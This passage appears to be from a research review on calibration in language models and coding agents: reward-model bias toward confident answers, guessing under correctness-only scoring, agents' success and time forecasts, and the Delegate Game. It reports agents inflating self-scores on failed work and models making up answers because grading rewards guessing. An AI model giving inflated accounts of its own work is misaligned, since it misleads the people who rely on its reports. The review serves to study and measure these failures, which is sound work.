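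The corrections improved discrimination much less. An AUROC of 0.56 is still close to chance. The corrected reward model lowered AUROC on five of the six tests when Mistral-7B answered directly, although it raised AUROC on GSM8K from 0.51 to 0.60 when the model reasoned first. Much of the improvement in ECE therefore came from stating lower confidence overall.

Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C checks whether an answer is right. PPO-M treats a chosen response as one that deserves confidence, and PPO-C does the same for a response that scores above average. Neither correction encourages the assistant to state its actual chance of success. Under PPO-C, the reward changes linearly with stated confidence, so if a response is likely to score even slightly above average, the best confidence rating is 10. The squared penalty used by Damani and colleagues avoids this problem.

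Both corrections slightly lowered answer quality. Llama3-8B scored 14.6 on Arena-Hard after ordinary PPO, 14.1 with the corrected reward model (PPO-M) and 13.7 with the corrected reward calculation (PPO-C). Strengthening PPO-C's correction by raising w from 0.5 to 2 cut ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.16 to 0.05, but lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.03 to 7.87 and the Arena-Hard score from 14.7 to 13.7. Including confidence requests in all single-turn prompts, instead of a quarter of them, also lowered PPO-M's MT-Bench score from 8.05 to 7.74.

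Adding the PPO-M terms to DPO worked better. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.10 and its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.62. Some of the drop in ECE came from the extra training data, since ordinary DPO on the same data lowered ECE to 0.21. Mistral-7B's Arena-Hard score rose, but Llama3-8B's fell from 15.9 to 14.7.

### Newer reward models

Reward models have improved since 2024, but they still prefer confident answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one of which led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time. Their main test used ordinary hedging rather than numerical ratings, comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X".

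All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. They also penalised hedges on correct answers. When only the correct answer carried a hedge, their accuracy at choosing it dropped by an average of 22.6%. Testing hedges is closer to normal RLHF than testing numerical ratings, because assistants often hedge without being asked to.

The newer models were somewhat sensitive to correctness, however. Fein and colleagues also had each reward model choose between labels of low, medium and high confidence, and measured how well its choice tracked whether it could pick out the right answer. On a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one, the best model reached 0.35 and the others ranged from 0.00 to 0.27.

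Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. They averaged a model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct answers, treated the difference as the direction that represents hedging, and removed that direction before the model computed its score. Afterwards, the reward models preferred direct answers on questions they had judged correctly and hedged answers on questions they had got wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%. The researchers did not train any assistants with these reward models, so the claim that bias in the newest reward models would make assistants overconfident is still an inference from the 2024 experiments.

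### Preference collapse

Preference training can also make a model overconfident without a bias towards confident language. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response to another. A model that reflected their preferences would give the preferred response 70% of the two responses' combined probability, but RLHF and DPO tend to push its share well above that. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traced this effect, called preference collapse, to the term in RLHF that keeps the model close to its starting point. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that preference collapse extends to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, right or wrong. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from between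 0.14 and 0.20 to between 0.02 and 0.07 by fine-tuning on exam questions with known answers. This shows that fine-tuning can restore calibration, but not that preference collapse caused the poor calibration, because the researchers did not vary the amount of collapse and measure the effect on calibration. They also chose models that were already poorly calibrated, and they measured the probabilities of answer letters rather than confidence the models wrote out.

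### Grading that rewards guessing

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks needs no reward model, but it rewards guessing, as most benchmarks do. When a right answer earns one point, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such scoring is why models still make up answers after post-training.

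A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs one point, the same guess is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, so "I don't know" is the better response. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t, and setting the penalty at t/(1 − t). For a chance p of being right, the expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

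This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9.

The researchers examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine, including the software engineering test SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, may still score an admission of ignorance lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts. The researchers therefore expect new tests for made-up answers to help little as long as the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

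The argument explains why a model attempts questions it can't answer, but not why it would claim to be 90% sure of the result. As *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out, a reward based only on correctness has no bias towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Inflated ratings need another explanation, such as the reward models' preference for confidence.

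In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to test Kalai and colleagues' argument, which Kalai's team had not done. They used two rewards to train Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both since superseded. One reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other was the same, except that an admission of ignorance earned 0. The table shows the averages over four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without looking anything up.

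| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B, two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before this training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two-level reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-level reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

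With the two-level reward, both models nearly stopped declining to answer. With the three-level reward, Llama3.1-8B's accuracy across all questions was 5.7 points lower than with the two-level reward, but it made about a third as many errors. When it did answer, it was right 60% of the time instead of 37%.

The training algorithm, GRPO, helps explain the difference. It compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, the two-level reward scores them all the same, so the model learns nothing from the question, while the three-level reward favours the admissions. If the group also contains enough right answers to raise its average above zero, the three-level reward discourages admissions. The model can therefore learn to decline mainly on questions it would get wrong.

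Wei and colleagues showed experimentally that training with this kind of scoring causes a model to stop admitting ignorance. Benchmark scoring may have the same effect, but that is still an inference, since it depends on how much developers train their models to do well on benchmarks. Experiments on a slightly newer model also suggest that scoring in training affects how often a model admits ignorance. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B rarely declined to answer, even when it was wrong. After training in which an explicit admission of uncertainty earned as much as a correct answer, it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% relative to its original level.

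Rewarding admissions of ignorance can make a model decline to answer too often. *KARL* (2026) found that this could happen early in training with a fixed three-level reward, though it also confirmed that two-level rewards eliminate such admissions. Once every response in a group admits ignorance, all of them earn the same reward, which leaves GRPO without a learning signal. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. The three-level runs by Wei and colleagues did not collapse, so the outcome depends on the model and the details of training.

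A model trained with a fixed penalty also learns only one confidence threshold for answering. With a penalty of 1, it should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, which may suit a quiz but not a question about drug doses. Some developers of these methods have trained a separate model for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains one model to follow whatever threshold it is given, and reports competitive calibration with little loss of general ability.

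## Predicting success before attempting a coding task

An estimate of success is most useful before a programming job starts, because the job can take an agent hours and a failed attempt may cost money or leave broken code behind. Barkan and colleagues collected such estimates in three experiments: one on short tasks, one on short tasks with money at stake, and one on longer jobs in which the model could update its estimate as it worked. Every model overestimated its chances in all three experiments.

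### One estimate per task

The first experiment used 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, where the model writes each function in a single reply. The researchers measured overconfidence (the average stated chance of success minus the share of tasks solved) and discrimination (how well the stated chances separated solved tasks from unsolved ones, measured by AUROC). They compared models within the Llama, GPT and Claude families, ranking the models in each family by their average score on four tests of coding and knowledge.

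Most of the models had an AUROC above chance, so their estimates were somewhat informative despite being too high. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in general ability, and discrimination seemed to improve too. But discrimination started low, and most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend in either measure.

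The Claude trend is based on few models and was harder to see a few months earlier. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, July 2025), a post written before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that more capable models were generally no better at predicting their success. Most models gave their highest rating, usually 100%, to between 50 and 100 of the tasks. GPT-4.1 put its chance of success above 50% on every task.

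Even a model with perfect self-knowledge probably could not have reached an AUROC of 1, because the researchers ran each task only once. A task that a model solves 70% of the time was recorded as either solved or failed. The researchers had no human results for comparison, but they cite earlier work by Trent Cash and colleagues in which models judged their own answers to trivia questions about as well as people did, or better. The models' AUROCs in that work were similar to those on the coding tasks.

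### Why inflated confidence loses money

Suppose a contract pays $1 for correct code and costs $1 for incorrect code. If the chance of success is p, the expected profit is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so the contract is worth accepting only if p is above 50%. A model with a 30% chance of success would lose 40 cents on average, but if it estimates its chance at 80%, it calculates an expected profit of 60 cents and accepts.

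Over many contracts, the average profit depends on which ones the model accepts. Let f be the share of contracts it could fulfil, TPR the share of those that it accepts, and FPR the share of the impossible ones that it accepts. With $1 at stake either way, the average profit per contract offered is

$$f \cdot \mathrm{TPR} - (1-f)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

When half the contracts are solvable, a model with perfect self-knowledge accepts only those and earns 50 cents per contract offered. A model that accepts everything earns nothing, because its gains and losses cancel out. When only 30% are solvable, the first model earns 30 cents per contract offered and the second loses 40 cents.

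In their July post, Barkan and colleagues applied this formula to the BigCodeBench estimates, weighting the tasks so that half were solvable. If GPT-4.1 accepted every contract it gave more than a 50% chance of success, it would accept all of them and earn nothing. If it accepted only those it rated above 97%, it would earn about 10 cents per contract, a fifth of the maximum. Its estimates were somewhat informative, but the useful differences were all among the high estimates.

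Choosing the threshold this way requires a record of the model's past results, which a model acting on its own estimates would not normally have. Even with the best threshold, the models did better than accepting or declining every task only when the mix of solvable and unsolvable tasks was fairly even. If nearly all tasks are solvable, accepting every task is close to the best policy, and if hardly any are, declining every task is.

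### Nine contracts in a row

The second experiment let the models make these decisions themselves. The prompt described the model as a software contractor trying to maximise its profit. The model received nine BigCodeBench contracts one after another, and for each it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code had passed. It got no feedback on contracts it declined. The full history stayed in the conversation, and the prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

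To make half the contracts solvable, Barkan and colleagues drew on 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Nine contracts, each either solvable or unsolvable, can form 2⁹ = 512 sequences, and the researchers ran each model once on every sequence. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the researchers had built the task set, so for those two models the researchers replaced any task that did not fit its solved or failed group.

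The selection makes this a weaker test of self-knowledge, because a model could separate tasks that every model solves from tasks that no model solves just by judging how hard each task is for models in general, without knowing anything about itself in particular.

The researchers measured the average estimate, the share of contracts accepted, the average profit and the AUROC at each of the nine positions in the sequence of contracts. Over the sequence, GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its estimates or the share it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the contracts it was offered, and its profit rose.

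Accepting half the contracts at random would also earn nothing, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet must have been choosing better than chance. Yet its AUROC did not improve with experience. Profit can rise without any gain in discrimination. Suppose, for example, that a model states 95% on 60% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the unsolvable ones, and 80% on all the others. If it accepts everything above 50%, it accepts every contract and earns nothing. If failures teach it to accept only tasks it rates above 90%, it accepts half the contracts and earns 10 cents per contract, even though its estimates have not changed.

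Among the other models, profits rose most for the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, again mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. AUROC improved slightly in most models but fell in several of the smaller ones. At the ninth contract, every model still predicted success on more than half of the tasks.

### Rational decisions from inflated estimates

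Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates. A rational contractor accepts a contract when it estimates that its chance of success is above some threshold, which may depend on how much money it has already made. The researchers grouped the decisions by the model's running profit, from −$8 to $8, and found the threshold in each group that best separated acceptances from refusals. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of every model's decisions.

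In the second step, they used the thresholds to work out how much each model valued money. At the threshold p, a rational model is indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value it places on a total profit of w dollars, then

$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Solving this for one level of profit after another gives the whole function u. It rose with profit for every model, as rationality requires. This second result adds little, however, because the equation can be rewritten as

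$$u(w+1) - u(w) = \frac{1-p}{p}\,\bigl(u(w) - u(w-1)\bigr)$$

If one extra dollar has positive value, then every extra dollar does, for any thresholds strictly between 0% and 100%. The evidence for rationality is therefore the first result, that models accepted the contracts they rated highly and declined those they rated lower.

The thresholds were above 50%, which the researchers interpret as risk aversion. With a threshold of 80%, for example, losing a dollar matters four times as much as gaining one. Many estimates were just above a high threshold, so a small drop in stated confidence could lead to a large drop in acceptances.

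A high threshold could also result from a model correcting for its own overconfidence. A model that had learned that its estimates were 30 points too high, and acted only to maximize average profit, would decline any contract it rated below 80%, so the decisions alone can't distinguish the two explanations. The prompt may have raised the threshold too, since it told the models to decline any contract they were not confident about.

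Barkan and colleagues also take the match between the model's estimates and its decisions as evidence that its stated confidence is its real expectation. This evidence is weakened by the reply format, because the model wrote its estimate just before its decision, on the same line, and may have chosen the decision to fit the number. The match does show that the estimates had consequences in this setting. If a model's stated chance of success is far too high, its decisions will tend to be wrong even when they follow sensibly from that number.

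### Estimates during longer tasks

The researchers turned reasoning off for the first two experiments. For the third, they used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that take many steps to fix, and this let them include models that reason. They left out one issue because of a technical problem. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file. It estimated its chance of eventually resolving the issue after each call, and once more after submitting its work. The researchers told each model in the prompt that they would judge it on the accuracy of its estimates rather than on its success.

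The study tested five OpenAI and five Claude models, some both with and without reasoning. All were overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each issue, but only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

Four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning) were significantly better at distinguishing the issues they would resolve from those they would fail at the end of the task than after the first tool call. In the Sonnet models, AUROC rose early and later fell below its starting point. Their confidence at first rose faster on the issues they went on to resolve, which separated these from the issues they would fail. But their confidence on the latter kept rising and eventually closed the gap. Several Sonnet models recovered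 some of the ability to tell the two apart when the researchers asked them to look back at the finished work.

Reasoning models did no better than the others on overconfidence or discrimination, and some did worse on both. This agrees with a finding reviewed by Liu and colleagues that long reasoning can improve a model's answers while making its self-assessment less accurate. The comparison included only four reasoning models (o1, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), and the two Claude models had a fairly small reasoning budget of 4,096 tokens.

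### Later models and harder tasks

The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current. But repeating the third experiment with today's models would reveal little, because they solve nearly all of its tasks. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports top scores of 96 to 97% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2026. A model that scores this high can overestimate its success rate by at most 4 points, and its AUROC would depend on fewer than 20 failures.

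*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have also replaced, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that requires changes to several files. One copy of each model attempted the task, and other copies estimated its chance of success. Before the attempt, the estimating copy could read the code but not run or change it. During the attempt, it saw the work so far, and afterwards it saw the proposed fix. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the fix before estimating.

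| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Average estimate three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| AUROC three-quarters of the way through | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Average estimate after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
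| AUROC after the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Average estimate after searching for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC after searching for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Before the attempt, all three models predicted success rates at least twice their actual rates. Their Brier scores were 0.33, 0.77 and 0.34. Predicting each model's true success rate on every task would have scored better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The estimates from GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 did contain a little information about which tasks they would solve, but with only 100 tasks, even their AUROCs are not clearly above chance.

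In all three models, estimates made before the attempt had a higher AUROC than those made after it. Each difference is too small to be reliable on its own, but together they suggest that seeing a plausible fix does not help a model judge whether it works. In one case, the copy that estimated before the attempt gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on an exact setting name that it could not look up. Another copy gave 82% after seeing a tidy fix that turned out to fail.

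Average confidence fell during the work in all three models tested by Kaddour and colleagues, whereas it had risen in the Claude Sonnet models tested by Barkan and colleagues. This may be because Barkan and colleagues asked the working model about its own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy to look for signs of confusion in the work. The drop in confidence did little to distinguish failures from successes. In Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and by 38 on tasks that failed.

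Searching for bugs lowered the estimates made after the attempt. In GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by about the same amount for good and bad fixes, so calibration improved but the estimates were no better at distinguishing good fixes from bad ones. In the other two models, they fell more for bad fixes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Earlier work on exam questions found that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. Kaddour and colleagues looked for a similar bias by having two of the models judge their own and each other's fixes on 25 tasks. Both models rated the fixes from GPT-5.2-Codex higher. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own fixes an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT-5.2-Codex's 91%. GPT-5.2-Codex also solved more of the full set of tasks, so a difference in quality could explain much of the gap in its ratings.

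*Blind Spots* (2026) suggests that newer models still overestimate their chance of success before attempting a task. The models estimated their chance of completing command-line tasks from the descriptions alone. On two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 and 15 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All the models gave lower estimates on the harder set, but their success rates fell further. The newest agents may not all overestimate themselves, since *AgentTime* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its finished work. These studies used different tasks and prompts, so they cannot show whether the improvement across Claude generations has continued.

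### Delegating a question instead of rating it

All these experiments rely on a number that the model writes, which may not reflect what the model can detect about its own chances. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids asking for a number by adapting a method from animal research that lets an animal opt out of a trial when it is unsure. In the paper's Delegate Game, the model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and the goal is for the two of them to get as many right as possible. Before the game, the model sees 50 earlier questions and which ones the teammate got right.

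Ackerman tested 17 models, including GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 3, all since superseded. He took questions from GPQA, a science test, and SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and used both sets in multiple-choice and short-answer form. He first recorded each model's answers in a separate test. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it got wrong in that test more often than those it got right.

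A model could also delegate only because a question looks difficult. Ackerman therefore used partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after removing the influence of others. He controlled for features of the question such as its topic and length. For models whose token probabilities were available, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

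The partial correlation between answering a question correctly beforehand and choosing to answer it in the game was significant for many models but never above 0.3, so it accounted for at most about 9% of the variation in decisions that remained after the controls. Few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions, though newer models generally did better.

A model may use its confidence well even if that confidence is often wrong, so correctness is a demanding standard for its decisions. For the multiple-choice questions, Ackerman therefore also compared the decisions with entropy, which measures how widely a model's probability was spread over the answer options in the earlier test. The partial correlation with entropy reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. This suggests that the models were better at acting on their uncertainty than at identifying their errors.

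### Models that would rather answer

Some models were reluctant to delegate even when the teammate had answered all 50 earlier questions correctly. Judging by that record, delegating was at least as good as answering, however sure the model was. Ackerman measured this bias towards answering by comparing how often a model answered questions it had got wrong with how often it delegated questions it had got right, taking the teammate's accuracy into account. He tested four OpenAI models on four sets of questions, and 15 of the 16 combinations showed a significant bias. He suggests this may explain why GPT-5 did poorly in the game.

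The direction of the bias varies by model. In an interim report on the same project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too rarely, while Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often. The pattern was broadly the same when there was no teammate and a model could skip a question instead, so the bias probably did not come from misjudging the teammate.

The models also relied on misleading cues, sometimes delegating the kinds of questions they were relatively good at. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy. For instance, several models were more likely to delegate questions that asked for a number, although they had done better than average on them.

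A model that combined its self-knowledge with the teammate's record could do better than either player alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on any set of questions, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. Most of the other models would have scored higher by always answering or always delegating, depending on which player was better.

### Avoiding an answer the model cannot see

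Ackerman's second test, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can predict what it would answer, rather than whether it would be right. The model sees a question from the earlier test and is told, truthfully or not, that its previous answer was wrong. It has to give a different answer without seeing the previous one, so it must work out what it would normally say and choose something else.

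Models sometimes change their answers just because the wording of the prompt has changed. Ackerman measured how often this happens with a neutral message saying that the model's response had been lost and asking it to choose again. He then calculated how much of the possible increase over this rate the model achieved in the game. If a model changed 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% in the game, it achieved 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, or 0.5. The best models reached about half of the possible increase, and many did much worse.

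A model could change its answers without any self-knowledge, by choosing at random, picking an option it considers implausible or making its choices noisier. Ackerman tested for each. A model that avoids its usual answer should often give its second choice from the earlier test, and GPT-4.1 did so in 57% of its changed answers on the science questions and 71% on the factual ones. On both sets of questions, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more often than expected in a way that none of the alternatives could explain.

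Three of the OpenAI models that were reluctant to delegate did best at anticipating their own answers. Deciding when to delegate and anticipating one's own answers therefore seem to be partly separate skills, and a model's bias towards answering does not mean it lacks self-knowledge in general. Even so, the successful models were more likely to change an answer when they had been unsure of it. If they had been predicting their answers clearly, they should have found it easiest to avoid the ones they were surest of.

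### The signal or its expression

The evidence suggests that overconfident estimates come from both a poor internal signal and a poor way of turning that signal into a number or a decision. In Ackerman's multiple-choice tests, the probability a model assigned to its top answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. If the internal signal is no better than that, a model that reported it accurately would still miss many of its errors. However, token probabilities measure the signal only indirectly and may understate its quality.

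Stated confidence seems to lose some of the information a model has about whether it will succeed. Ackerman asked the models whose token probabilities were available how confident they were of getting each question right, and compared these ratings with their decisions in the Delegate Game. The ratings depended more than the decisions on surface features of the questions and, in most cases, less on the model's own uncertainty. When a model rates its confidence, it may partly be estimating how hard the question looks.

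*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports this explanation with experiments that strengthened or weakened the activation patterns associated with confidence. Strengthening the patterns made models decline fewer questions, and weakening them made models decline more. Token probabilities and stated confidence each captured only part of the information in the activations. Stated confidence predicted whether an answer was right less well than token probabilities did, but it still helped predict whether the model would decline.

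*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) similarly found that stated confidence predicted a model's later decision to commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This is a reason for caution about the contract experiment, where stated chances also closely matched decisions, because stated chances can predict what a model will do without reliably predicting whether it will succeed.

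We don't know how much post-training contributes to the weak signal or to its poor expression. Barkan and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results don't isolate the effect of post-training, and the improvement across Claude generations may have other causes. Ackerman attributes the OpenAI models' reluctance to delegate to a "personality" produced by RLHF. This is plausible because the four models from that company behaved consistently, but they may share more than their post-training. Base models would struggle with the rules of either game, but running the games on an instruction-tuned model before and after its preference training would at least show what that step changes.

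## Coding agents that estimate their own time and grade their own work

*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a research post from August 2026, checks coding agents' estimates of how long a job will take, and their later assessments of how well it went, against measurements. The researchers used Claude Code and Codex, the programs through which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models run commands and edit files. They tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer versions have since replaced most of these models.

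### Two sets of tasks and two ways of asking

ProgramBench has 200 tasks. The agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, has no internet access, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The agent's score is the share of hidden tests the new program passes. The other set, AgentTime, combines 235 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks in areas such as software engineering, computer use and research. A third of them are exam-style questions, which an agent can finish far sooner than it can rebuild a program.

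In the same-turn version of the experiment, the researchers used a single prompt to ask the agent to forecast how many minutes the task would take, do the task, and then score its own work from 0 to 100. The forecast could affect the work, since an agent that has just written "90 minutes" might keep going for longer. In the separate-turn version, the agent made the forecast in one session and did the task in another. The researchers asked for the score in a new message after the work was done.

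### Forecasts of running time

The same-turn experiment used ProgramBench, with Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex.

| Model | Average forecast | Average running time | Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 | Slope (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 99 minutes | 85 minutes | 64% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72 minutes | 17.5 minutes | 1% | 0.19 |

The slope comes from fitting a line to the logarithms of the forecast $\hat T$ and the actual time $T$:

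$$\log \hat T = \alpha + \beta \log T$$

Forecasts rise in proportion to the actual time if β is 1, although they may all be too long by the same factor, and don't vary with it if β is 0. At 0.24, a task that took ten times as long got a forecast only about 1.7 times as long. Both models gave nearly the same forecast, around an hour and a half, whatever the task. Opus 4.8 looks well calibrated mainly because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. On runs that took less than 25 minutes, it overestimated by about as much as GPT-5.5 did.

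In the separate-turn version, Opus 5 and Sol made forecasts from the task description alone, then with the documentation, and then with a sandbox where they could try things out. Neither model became consistently more accurate as it got more information, and Sol's forecasts grew longer.

On the 235 AgentTime tasks, Fable 5 overestimated its running time about threefold and Sol about sevenfold. An agent that gives up early will also finish sooner than it forecast, so the runs that scored at least 95% are a fairer test. In those runs, Fable 5 overestimated its time 3.1-fold (124 tasks) and Sol 9.9-fold (136 tasks). The error was largest on short tasks, and some forecasts for jobs of several hours were about right.

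These multiples depend on the mix of tasks as well as on the model. *AgentTime*, the October 2026 paper that followed the post, used a revised set of 222 tasks, of which fewer than a quarter were exam-style questions. On this set, Sol's forecasts were about three times too long, down from seven. Forecasts from Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, were 1.3 times too long, and GPT-6 Astra's were 1.4 times too long. Because Sol's overestimate fell by more than half with no change of model, the lower figure for Fable 5.1 is only weak evidence that newer training improved its forecasts.

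The newer forecasts did vary with task length, with slopes between 0.89 and 1.12, but individual forecasts were still typically too high or too low by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. Controlling how long it worked was a separate ability from predicting how long it would need, and Astra was much more accurate at it, typically missing by a factor of only 1.18 when told to work for a set time.

### Borrowed human estimates

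The long forecasts might come from human working times, which are common in training text. The researchers tested this in 4,100 new sessions by asking Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". If a model were repeating a human estimate as its own, its answers for "you" and "a skilled human professional" would match.

Fable 5's estimates for a human were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Both models' estimates for themselves were slightly shorter than their estimates for another AI agent. Changing "complete" to "finish" moved the estimates by only 7 to 11%, so wording alone does not explain the large gap between the human and self estimates. In one extreme case, Fable 5 estimated that rebuilding the programming-language software LuaJIT would take it 480 minutes and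 a human 240,000 minutes, or about two years of full-time work.

This rules out simple copying across the whole set of tasks, but a model could still start from a human time and shorten it too little. The results for short tasks fit that explanation, since neither model expected to be faster than a person on them, and both overestimated the length of these tasks most. On long tasks, both models expected to be about ten times as fast as a person, and their forecasts were more accurate.

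A model also has no information about how fast it is running, which it would need for a good forecast (Garikaparthi, 2026, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*). Writing 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through an online service and 20 on a home computer. In that study, GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, underestimated, with median forecasts of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time. Their forecasts had no significant correlation with how long the tasks took, so their smaller median errors are not evidence that they had better information about their own speed.

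Garikaparthi also asked models which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 pairs, the task labelled harder was faster, and GPT-5 chose correctly in only two of them. This suggests it was judging by apparent difficulty, as Ackerman suspected models do when they rate their confidence.

Agents estimate how long their work took much more accurately when they can look up the answer. *AgentTime* asked each agent how long a finished run had taken, using 23 tasks. Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.07 when it could see the record of its work, which included timestamps and command durations. After the researchers removed this timing information, Sol's error rose to a factor of 5.4, and the errors of Fable 5.1 and Astra rose to about 2.6. The edited records also left out the models' hidden reasoning, so the missing timing information may not explain the whole increase. Still, the accurate estimates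 seem to have come mostly from reading the record rather than from any internal sense of time.

### Scores for finished work

An agent can score its finished work without knowing its own running speed, and the score concerns ability more directly than a time estimate does. The table shows self-scores on ProgramBench. The last column is approximate because it is the sum of the average error and the average test score.

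| Model | When asked for a score | Average test score | Average error in self-score | Implied average self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Same turn | 65.1% | about +20 points | about 85 |
| GPT-5.5 | Same turn | 60.5% | about +20 points | about 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Separate turn | 82.0% | +7 points | about 89 |
| Opus 5 | Separate turn | 96.8% | −11 to −15 points | 82 to 86 |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave themselves high scores even on tasks they failed, and their self-ratings had little relation to how well they had done. Sol had a smaller average error but made some very large ones, such as giving itself scores in the mid-90s for programs that passed fewer than half the tests. Opus 5 usually underrated itself, for example giving itself 86 on two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. But when Opus 5 and Sol tried to rebuild the PHP language, they scored only 7% and 14.5%. Both recognised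 that the work had gone badly but still guessed around 70%.

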